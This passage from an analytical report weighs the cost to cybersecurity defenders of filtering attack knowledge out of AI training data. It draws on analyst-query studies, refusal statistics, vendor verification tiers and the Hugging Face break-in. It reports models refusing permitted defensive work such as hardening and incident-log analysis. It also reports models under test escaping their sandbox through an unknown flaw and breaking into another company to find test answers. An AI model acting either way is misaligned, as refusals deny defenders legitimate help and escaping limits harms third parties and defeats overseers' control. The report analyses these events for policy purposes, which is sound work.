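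The list also leaves out investigating break-ins, which is some of the hardest work, although O*NET's description of the occupation mentions responding to them. O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* lists this work under a separate occupation, whose description covers maintaining firewalls, responding to intrusions and carrying out forensic investigations. An estimate based on the 11 core tasks in the analyst list alone would probably understate the need for attack knowledge.

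That second occupation covers security engineers, a job title that doesn't reliably indicate what work someone does. A security engineer may do mostly level 0 work at one firm but mostly investigate how attackers broke in at another.

### What security staff ask models

Records of real requests are closer to the question than jobs or tasks, because much of a defender's work never goes to a model. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Three researchers sorted the queries by what the analyst was trying to do:

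| Purpose | Share of queries | Attack knowledge the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding or writing commands | 31% | Level 0 to explain what a command does, level 2 to say why an intruder might use it |
| Writing and editing text | 22% | Usually level 0 |
| Understanding or writing code and scripts | 11% | Level 0 to 2 |
| Everything else, including malware, networks and chat | 36% | Mixed |

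A typical writing request was to "make this better". An attack-free model could correct the grammar of an incident report without understanding the incident, but it might also change a technical phrase that should have stayed the same.

Commands are harder to classify. Suppose an analyst finds a command that makes a program start whenever an employee logs in. A model trained on the operating system's manual could explain the command, which is level 0 work. It would need level 2 knowledge to point out that intruders use the same feature to keep their access after a restart. GPT-4 often did both, explaining the parts of a command and then highlighting anything suspicious.

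An attack-free model could have answered 22% of the 3,090 queries well, counting only the writing requests. If literal explanations of every command and script would have been enough, the share rises to 64%, not counting anything in the last row.

Singh and colleagues also found that only 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% did, and these all came from seven analysts. This slightly favours the higher figure, because it suggests that analysts mostly wanted an explanation and made the judgement themselves. But an analyst who doesn't ask for a verdict may still rely on the model's comments about what looks suspicious.

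The study is limited to one company and an old model that had no access to the company's systems. Analysts couldn't enter confidential data, which may have led them to ask about isolated commands more than whole investigations. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, but excluding that analyst didn't change the order of the ten most common purposes. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

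A newer study, *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026), suggests a larger role for investigation. It covers Reddit discussions from December 2022 to September 2025. Of 325 posts about how people used language models in security operations, 43% mentioned sorting alerts or responding to incidents, 27% scripting, 26% reporting and documentation, 17% threat analysis, and 6% training, compliance and other minor uses.

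The shares add up to more than 100% because one post could mention several uses. Nath and colleagues recorded 436 uses in all. Alert sorting, incident response and threat analysis made up 44% of these, and scripting, reporting and the minor uses made up another 44%. The rest involved looking up or explaining information, which could be at any level.

Reddit users may be more interested in new tools than most defenders are, and their posts are not records of actual use. The researchers also searched for terms such as "SOC AI", which would miss many discussions of server settings or audits. Both studies therefore concentrate on the part of defence where attack knowledge matters most. Even there, a good deal of the demand was for help with writing and scripts. Requests from administrators and compliance staff would probably require less knowledge of attacks, but neither study measured them.

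When posts about scripting named a type of tool, 89% of the mentions were of general-purpose assistants, and the share for reporting was 90%. For alert sorting and incident response, 59% of the mentions were of products made for security. A filter on a general assistant might therefore affect fewer investigations than the overall figures suggest, but only if the security products run on models trained on unfiltered data. Many presumably use a general model underneath.

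### How much protection the basics give

If demand is measured in hours of work, an hour spent on a harmless setting counts as much as an hour that prevents a break-in. An alternative is to estimate how much protection comes from measures that defenders can apply with little knowledge of attacks.

CIS has tried to measure this for its CIS Controls, which contain 153 specific safeguards. It recommends that every organisation start with a basic group of 56, according to Government Technology's *CIS releases new data road maps to guide cyber upgrades*. In its Community Defense Model, CIS examined five common types of attack: malware, ransomware, web application hacking, misuse by insiders, and targeted intrusions. It identified the techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue that attackers use in each type and recorded which safeguards defend against them.

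The basic group of safeguards defended against 77% of the techniques, and all 153 safeguards defended against 91%, according to Help Net Security's *Cyber defense*. So about a third of the safeguards provided 85% of the full set's coverage. Tripwire, a security vendor, reports that the basic group's coverage ranged from 77% to 86% for individual attack types. CIS (2021) put the full set's coverage of the whole catalogue at about 86%.

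These percentages are shares of techniques, not of attacks, and the share of attacks stopped can be higher or lower. Suppose an attack needs five techniques in a row, and each has an independent 77% chance of being one that the basic group covers. The chance that the group covers at least one is 1 − 0.23^5, or more than 99.9%, so almost every such attack would fail if covering a technique always stopped it.

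The 77% figure from CIS is decent evidence that basic measures are relevant to most common attack techniques, but it doesn't mean that they stop 77% of attacks. Attackers can choose their techniques, and if an attacker has three ways to complete a step, the chance that at least one is uncovered is 1 − 0.77^3, or 54%. Even a safeguard that covers a technique may fail to stop it, for example because an administrator applied it to only half the servers. CIS was also measuring the value of its own product.

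The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme provides more direct evidence. It certifies organisations that apply five kinds of control: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, access control and malware protection. Three of these closely match tasks in the table that opens this section.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet were mitigated with the controls, and none without them. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a 2019 paper on the scheme's effectiveness, describes the threats more narrowly, as attacks that exploit vulnerabilities remotely with widely available tools. That excludes, for instance, an employee who steals records she has permission to read.

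The 99% figure may also be out of date, because attackers now exploit some vulnerabilities before a patch exists. Installing updates promptly should still prevent many break-ins, since Verizon found that attackers most often get in by exploiting a vulnerability.

Insurance data also seem to support the scheme. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, a UK minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely than others to make a claim. The controls are unlikely to cause the whole difference. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have applied the controls anyway, and the evaluators suggest that such organisations may already be more inclined towards security.

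*Mind the security gap* notes high-profile compromises at organisations that held the certificate when they were attacked. Like the SolarWinds breach, these cases don't show how common such failures are.

On balance, the evidence suggests that level 0 and 1 work prevents many ordinary attacks on organisations that haven't already done it. The evidence is much less informative about targeted attacks, where an intruder can look for whatever the basic controls miss.

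### An estimate for security teams

The estimate below is the share of work in US security jobs that stays at levels 0 and 1. It uses CyberSN's 2026 shares because they don't overlap, leaves out sales jobs, and assumes that each posting represents the same amount of work.

The first step is to split the Defense group into engineers and analysts. In Crouse's counts, the two kinds of engineer account for 76,523 of the 122,019 postings in the three relevant roles (63%), and analysts account for the other 37%. This split is a rough estimate for the whole group, because Defense contains 11 roles and the counts are from 2024.

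The percentages in the third and fourth columns are judgements, not measurements. Multiplying each by the group's share of postings gives the number of percentage points it adds to the total:

| Group | Share of postings | Low-level work, low assumption | Low-level work, high assumption | Points added, low | Points added, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, risk and compliance | 15.1% | 75% | 95% | 11.3 | 14.3 |
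| Management, planning and education | 18.6% | 60% | 90% | 11.2 | 16.7 |
| Defense engineers | 26.6% | 50% | 90% | 13.3 | 23.9 |
| Defense analysts | 15.8% | 20% | 40% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Product security | 13.1% | 20% | 60% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Offense, response and research | 10.7% | 10% | 30% | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **43%** | **72%** |

The range for analysts comes from Singh and colleagues' query data. Writing made up 22% of queries, which suggests a low estimate of about 20%. Adding half of the questions about commands gives 37.5%, or a high estimate of roughly 40%. This treats the share of queries as the share of working time, which is inaccurate but better than guessing without data.

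The other ranges are based on the kinds of work in each row. Compliance staff mostly compare requirements and write policies, but they sometimes rank the risk of an intrusion. Managers spend much of their time on budgets and staff, while the security architects in the same row decide whether a design would resist an attack. Product security includes maintaining the tools that check code (level 0) and judging the flaws those tools find (level 2). The specialists in the last row also write reports.

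The total depends most on the assumed share of engineers' work that needs little knowledge of attacks. Raising that share from 50% to 90%, with everything else fixed, adds 10.6 points to the total, more than a third of the gap between the low and high estimates. Both values are plausible, since some engineers write detection rules and help investigate intrusions, while others mostly apply baselines, install updates and manage permissions. A survey asking a few hundred engineers to log a week's tasks would narrow the estimate more than another count of job postings.

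For a narrow filter, the important line is between levels 2 and 3. If everyone in Offense, Response and Research needed level 3 knowledge for all their work and nobody else ever did, the model could still do 89% of the work. The real figure could be higher, because penetration testers also write reports, or lower, because some Defense analysts need to know exactly how an attacker's tool behaves. The width of the filter probably matters more than any single assumption in the table.

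The estimate also assumes that people can divide work neatly between a model and a specialist. Suppose a project raises 20 questions, each with an independent 5% chance of needing level 2 knowledge. An attack-free model would know enough to answer 95% of the questions, but would have only a 36% chance (0.95^20) of being able to handle the whole project. In the other 64% of projects, someone would have to notice the questions that need level 2 knowledge. If people judge a model by whether it can finish a job unaided, its usefulness could be well below the range in the table.

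### Demand outside security teams

People without security jobs do much defensive work. The administrator who hardens a server may also fix printers, and the owner of a small firm may be the only person there who installs updates. CyberSeek includes some technical jobs with heavy security duties, but no count of job postings can include an owner who spends half an hour a month on backups.

Britain gives an idea of how many such organisations there are. The Record reports that more than 5 million organisations were eligible for Cyber Essentials in 2024, but just over 31,000 held a certificate. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 516 organisations that had never obtained one, and 72% of them used no other security scheme, standard or set of principles. Most of the security work they still need to do is probably level 0 or 1, such as switching on automatic updates and removing old accounts.

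They may not ask for the help they need, though. The organisations that had never been certified rated their concern about a successful attack at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for scheme users. An owner who isn't worried about attacks is unlikely to ask a model how to prevent them. A model could still help by suggesting secure settings unprompted while setting up the firm's email.

A developer who asks a model for a login page needs the page to avoid common flaws. Often that only means following a standard pattern, such as keeping what a visitor types separate from the commands sent to a database, which takes level 1 knowledge. Reviewing an unusual piece of code for flaws takes level 2, and developers can make far more of these requests than a security team could.

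Nobody has published a count that would allow a proper estimate of this outside demand, so the figures here only illustrate how it could change the result. If it were as large as the security teams' own demand, and 70% to 95% of it stayed at levels 0 and 1, those levels would make up 56% to 84% of the combined demand. If most of it came from developers reviewing code, and only 40% were at those levels, the low end would be 41%, slightly below the estimate for security teams alone.

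## Who would bear the cost of filtering

If a developer left attack material out of its next model's training data, malware analysts and penetration testers would probably lose much of the model's help. People who apply server settings and write backup policies might hardly notice, but they could be affected more if they sometimes need specialist help themselves or depend on specialists whose work has become slower.

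Nobody seems to have tested which defenders struggle when given a filtered model, so the closest evidence comes from refusals. Refusals also keep attack knowledge from defenders, but they depend on how dangerous a request looks, whereas a filtered model's failures depend on how much attack knowledge the answer requires.

### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems while professionals attack them. Every prompt came from a defender with permission to do the work, but the models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, whose weights are public, refused 6.6%.

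The rates varied greatly by task. The last column gives the attack knowledge that each task usually takes:

| Task | Refused | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% | 0–1 |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% | 2–3 |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% | 2 |
| Incident response | 18.9% | 2–3 |
| Log analysis | 0% | 0–2 |

Hardening takes little knowledge of attacks, yet models refused requests for help with it most often. This suggests that something other than the attack knowledge required triggered the refusals.

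The wording of the prompts may be one reason for the refusals. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the others. "Shell" is also the everyday name for the program in which administrators type commands, so a student could easily use it in a harmless question about settings.

These terms can't explain most of the refusals, though. The two rates average out at 12.2% only if about 5% of the prompts contained such a term, and those prompts would account for roughly one refusal in eight. Campbell and colleagues also measured how well different features of the prompts predicted refusals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attack terms and claims of authorisation together scored 0.572, while embeddings, numerical summaries of the whole prompt, scored 0.827. The researchers conclude that models react to prompts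 that resemble harmful ones in meaning. But embeddings capture style and vocabulary as well as meaning, and a rare term always predicts poorly on its own, so these scores don't cleanly separate the effect of meaning from the effect of particular terms.

The test with claims of authorisation is more informative. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said something like "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 13.7% of the same set of tasks when the researchers removed those statements. The tasks needed the same attack knowledge both times, so the wording must have caused the difference.

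None of this fully explains the figure for hardening. It may come from a small number of prompts, since the type of task predicted refusals barely better than chance (0.569). Some students were also presumably hardening machines that an attacker had already entered, and shutting out an intruder takes more attack knowledge than applying a baseline. The researchers assigned tasks to categories by keyword, so they may have put some of these questions under hardening. They didn't record how much attack knowledge each answer required. The refusals probably had more to do with how the requests looked than with the attack knowledge they required.

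The overall rate is also a poor estimate for today's defenders because the models date from 2024 and few administrators work under constant attack. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the paper's count includes evasive answers and vague advice, which the researchers detected by searching for typical phrases.

Filtering would affect these tasks differently. A model trained without material on attacks could help a student with a baseline setting even if the student used the word "exploit", because its training would not lead it to treat the question as dangerous. The same model might accept every request for log analysis but fail to detect an intruder in the logs.

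### What Anthropic means to allow

Developers now draw finer distinctions than the 2024 models did. Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should block. These classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests before the main model answers. The levels in the table are estimates and are not part of Anthropic's list.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment | Attack knowledge |
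|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Configuring firewalls, deploying patches, awareness training, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow | Level 0 to 3 |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Mostly level 2 |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block | Level 2 or 3 |
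| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software, stealing data | Block | Mostly level 3 |

Most of the routine work covered so far is in the benign category, which fits the claim that the burden of filtering falls on specialists. But malware analysis is also in that category, and it is about as specialised as defensive work gets. Anthropic sorted the activities by how much they help attackers compared with defenders, and malware analysis mainly helps defenders.

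A filter can't separate benign uses from prohibited ones when both depend on the same knowledge. An analyst who wants to know how a program hides on a computer needs much the same knowledge as somebody writing a program that hides. If the developer removes that knowledge, the model can't help either of them. For specialists, a filter could therefore be considerably worse than a well-targeted refusal.

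Real safeguards sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic does this deliberately so that fewer harmful requests get through, and calls the buffer a safety margin. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, practitioners complained that the buffer was far too wide. SC Media quoted an IBM researcher who said the model rejected anything remotely related to security, including reading a blog post, and a security veteran who said that even "write secure code" set off the safeguards. These are anecdotes, but the second involves a request any programmer might make.

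Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as cybersecurity, and it is a share of all users' sessions, most of which presumably have nothing to do with security. The rate for security users could therefore be much higher. If 4% of sessions concerned security and the safeguards interrupted half of those, the interruptions would affect only 2% of all sessions.

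The rate has since fallen. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that users of Fable 5.1 were less likely to trigger the safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests of the next version showed about 55% fewer blocks than with 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those two subjects made up nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 concerned cybersecurity.

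Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the blocks it removed weren't protecting anyone. The company had acknowledged at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal. It was able to loosen them within months because the classifiers are separate from the main model. A developer who filtered too much out of the training data would have to retrain the model, or at least train it further on the missing text.

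### Who gets which kind of access

In October 2026, Anthropic divided its verification programme for security professionals into three tiers. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), with the levels again added as estimates:

| Access | Intended work | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Main level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | Reviewing code, patching known problems, sorting alerts | Nobody needs to | None | 0–2 |
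| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days | 2 |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer | 3 |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None set | 3 |

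The tiers match the levels of attack knowledge fairly well, but the Defense tier is open to more than specialists. Anthropic recommends it for the whole security team except those who need more, and for developers and other employees whose work involves security. There is no default limit on the number of users.

Some of these people may not need level 2 knowledge and may want access only because the ordinary safeguards interrupt them too often. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's general models "block most cyber work" and that it is still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. Still, the company evidently expects demand from well beyond malware analysts and penetration testers.

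To get access, an individual also needs government-issued photo identification. An organisation applying for the Defense tier must confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the credentials that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will need phishing-resistant authentication and will have to stop using long-lived keys. A small firm that doesn't yet meet these requirements may need help most, although the requirements make it harder for an intruder to steal the firm's access.

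OpenAI has a similar scheme, which began as a pilot in February 2026, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In May, OpenAI announced a limited preview of a specialised model in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). By August, the company's wider security project, Daybreak, had separate Blue and Red tiers and a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

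The latest model in the series came out in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities and confirm they are real while staying within limits researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a few approved customers could use it at first.

Anthropic mostly gives vetted users the same models with fewer safeguards, while OpenAI also trains separate models for them. Training separate models would be easier to combine with filtering, because the public and specialist models could learn from different text. There is no sign that OpenAI uses different text for the two, and GPT-6 Cyber may well share most of its training with the company's public models.

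Both schemes give the companies a lot of power over their customers' security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Filtering wouldn't remove that problem, because if only a vetted group could use an unfiltered model, someone would still have to choose the group.

### The Hugging Face break-in

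Vetting works best for people who know in advance that they will need it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did not find out that it needed vetting until a break-in was under way in July 2026.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI intruder working on its own uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of its actions and wanted to use language models to reconstruct what it had done.

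Hugging Face first tried leading models from commercial providers. To analyse the attack, it had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. In a later report quoted by Fortune (2026), it said Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work". The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

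OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing their ability to carry out attacks, with some safeguards reduced. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that was supposed to limit their internet access, used it to get around the restriction, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access scheme, which was useful for future work, but Hugging Face had already begun its investigation with other models.

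Most organisations are less prepared than Hugging Face, which already had the staff and machines to run a large model. Suppose the same thing happened to the firm with the booking application. Its administrator has spent the year on baselines, permissions and backup tests, and on Saturday night she needs to know which of several thousand commands did real damage. Even if Anthropic meets its two-day target, she would not get a decision until Monday.

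The case also shows that the type of task is a poor predictor of who will have trouble. The safeguards blocked Hugging Face while it was analysing logs in response to an incident, although Campbell and colleagues found no refusals in log analysis and Anthropic lists both log analysis and incident response as benign. Hugging Face's logs were full of working attack commands, which many students' logs presumably are not.

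A filtered model would have failed differently. It might have accepted all 17,000 records and sorted them by time, but Hugging Face also needed to separate real damage from actions meant to distract it, which takes at least level 2 knowledge. If the model confidently gave a wrong list of stolen credentials, that could be worse than a refusal, because the administrator might leave a stolen password in use.

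OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test, but a developer can't switch off a filter in the same way, so a model trained without attack material might have been less able to break in. However, the models' general coding skill might have been enough to find the flaws, and a company that wants to measure the greatest possible danger probably wouldn't test a filtered model.

### The "safety penalty"

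In *The safety penalty*, a blog post for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the Hugging Face case to argue that safeguards now favour attackers. When a model refuses to explain a malicious program, an analyst has to do the work by hand, which takes time that responders don't have. Attackers avoid this delay because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse, or remove the safety training from one that does.

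Bianco accepts that the trade was worthwhile when the restricted commercial models were much better than anything an attacker could run privately, but says that models with public weights have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. Bianco therefore recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep an alternative ready. Hugging Face recommended much the same, though it added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

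The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence of harm than Bianco suggests. Bianco says the change of model delayed the response, but Hugging Face didn't say by how long in its first account, and it thought the analysis had gone unusually fast. Talos also belongs to a company that sells security products, so it has an interest in how freely those products can use AI. The general point about attackers' choices is harder to dismiss.

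If one developer filters its model while capable unfiltered models remain available, attackers can use those, and the developer's own customers have a weaker assistant. The filter would then protect people only to the extent that the filtered model was otherwise better than the alternatives. A developer whose model is well ahead therefore has more reason to filter it than one whose model an attacker could easily replace.

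Anthropic does not appear to have publicly answered Bianco directly, but it had set out its general position four days earlier in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The company argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model, and that users who can receive only a particular result, such as a patch or a security alert, are much less dangerous. Anthropic therefore wants to offer more of those results while continuing to restrict direct access.

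This is a reasonable answer for tasks that a product's designers can foresee. It is less useful to an analyst who is examining an unfamiliar program and whose questions depend on one another. Anthropic offers the Defense tier for such analysts, which would remove much of Bianco's objection if it worked as intended, but it warns that approved users may still have some requests blocked.

### How a specialist's loss reaches everyone else

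Even a defender who never asks a model about attacks uses the work of people who do. Such work quickly followed the Hugging Face incident. Willison (2026) notes that the maker of the software through which OpenAI's models escaped released a new version, with eight CVE records credited to OpenAI. Administrators elsewhere only had to install the new version. Elastic, a security vendor, reconstructed the attack to help its customers detect similar ones.

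Suppose specialists lose access to an unfiltered model and this kind of work takes them longer. The patch manager then waits longer for a label showing whether attackers can automate an exploit, and the rule that would have raised an alert on the booking server arrives a week late. Neither defender would connect the delay to a language model's training data.

How much this matters can be worked out for an invented group of 100 defenders. Suppose 20 are specialists, and a filter lowers each one's output by 10% compared with having an unfiltered model. The other 80 lose nothing directly, but a fraction *p* of the specialists' percentage loss passes on to each of them. The average loss across all 100 is

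0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × *p* × 10%.

| Share passed on (*p*) | Loss per specialist | Loss per other defender | Average loss | Part of the total borne by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 6.0% | 67% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 80% |

If each of the other defenders loses a quarter as much as a specialist, together they bear half of the total loss. The fraction at which this happens depends on how many defenders are specialists. If 5 in every 100 are, it would be about 5%. If 50 are, the others could never bear more than half.

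The choice of 20 specialists roughly matches the lower figure from the job postings, but the 10% loss is arbitrary. The example also leaves out any benefit from making attacks harder, which ordinary defenders would share. It treats a lost hour of backup testing and a lost hour of malware analysis as equally serious, which they usually aren't.

Nobody has measured *p*. It would be low if other specialists could quickly fill the gap. For example, if ten companies are studying the same malicious program and nine are slow, customers of all ten may still benefit from what the tenth publishes. It would be higher for software that only one or two people understand. It might also be higher than it first seems, because specialists protect their own employers before writing free advice for everyone else, and may cut the advice first if they have less time.

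A small number of people write the baselines, advisories and detection rules that many others use. Losing their help would therefore affect many people, but their small number also makes them fairly easy to exempt. A developer could bring *p* close to zero for widely used products by giving an unfiltered model to a few hundred organisations. A malware analyst at a regional hospital would still be worse off, because her work protects only the hospital and nobody would think to exempt her.

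### Why verification isn't enough

Trusted access could help Hugging Face only because the knowledge was already in the models' weights. If the developers had filtered out everything at levels 2 and 3, lifting the safeguards would have changed nothing. The developer has to supply the knowledge somehow, and the three main ways of doing so suit different people:

| Remedy | What the defender gets back | Where it falls short |
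|---|---|---|
| A separate unfiltered model for vetted users | Help with open-ended work at levels 2 and 3 | Emergencies for which nobody applied in advance |
| Documents in the prompt | Facts that someone has already written down | Judgements about an unfamiliar attack |
| Products that return only finished results | Patches, alerts and similar results | Questions the product's designers didn't foresee |

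**A separate model** is the most complete remedy and the most expensive. A developer could pretrain two large models, one with attack material and one without, or train a copy of the filtered model further on that material. The second option would be much cheaper, but it isn't clear whether adding attack material late in training would produce as good an assistant for analysts as including it from the start. With either option, the developer would have to guard the unfiltered model closely, because anyone who stole it would have the knowledge the filter was meant to keep from them.

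Applicants for such a model also need the same vetting as applicants for today's tiers. If all the best models were filtered, a mistaken rejection would matter more than it does now, because the applicant couldn't fall back on a public model that knew the subject but sometimes refused to discuss it. She could use an unfiltered model with public weights, as Hugging Face did, but so could an attacker.

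Supplying documents is the easiest remedy, though attackers can do this too. An administrator who has a vendor's advisory may need nothing else. Documents are less help to a responder facing a new attack, because nobody has written about it yet. An experienced analyst could add general descriptions of how intruders behave, but she would have to know enough to choose the right ones.

Products that return finished results give customers only limited access to a model's attack knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns each flaw with its category, severity and a suggested fix. The customer can't ask the scan for an exploit, and a person has to approve each patch. Enterprise customers can use Claude Security without joining the verification programme.

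The rules for other companies' products follow the same idea. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose staff use Claude on a customer's behalf and give the customer only reviewed work. It also accepts defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

This would help the firm with the booking application more than a tier for professionals would, because the administrator wouldn't have to prove that she is a specialist or even know which question to ask. Some of the help is free to the projects that most need it. Anthropic launched regular scans for open-source software in October (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits.

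Finished results aren't entirely safe. Anthropic notes that people can sometimes build an exploit from a patch, and an attacker might submit a copy of somebody else's open-source code and learn about a flaw before its users do. Even so, the attacker gets much less help than from a model that plans and carries out the attack. The more important limitation is that someone has to design the product around a known task. The administrator couldn't learn from a scan of the firm's code what an intruder did on Saturday night, but could learn it from a company that uses an unfiltered model to investigate break-ins for its clients.

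All of these arrangements except supplied documents need an unfiltered model to exist somewhere. They would probably work well for large security teams that can pass the vetting and for small firms content to buy the result. The people most likely to be poorly served are administrators and in-house analysts who do most of their own security work and occasionally have a level 2 question. These people, who far outnumber penetration testers, could still ask an ordinary model if the filter were narrow, but with a wide filter each would have to find a specialist, apply for access or guess.
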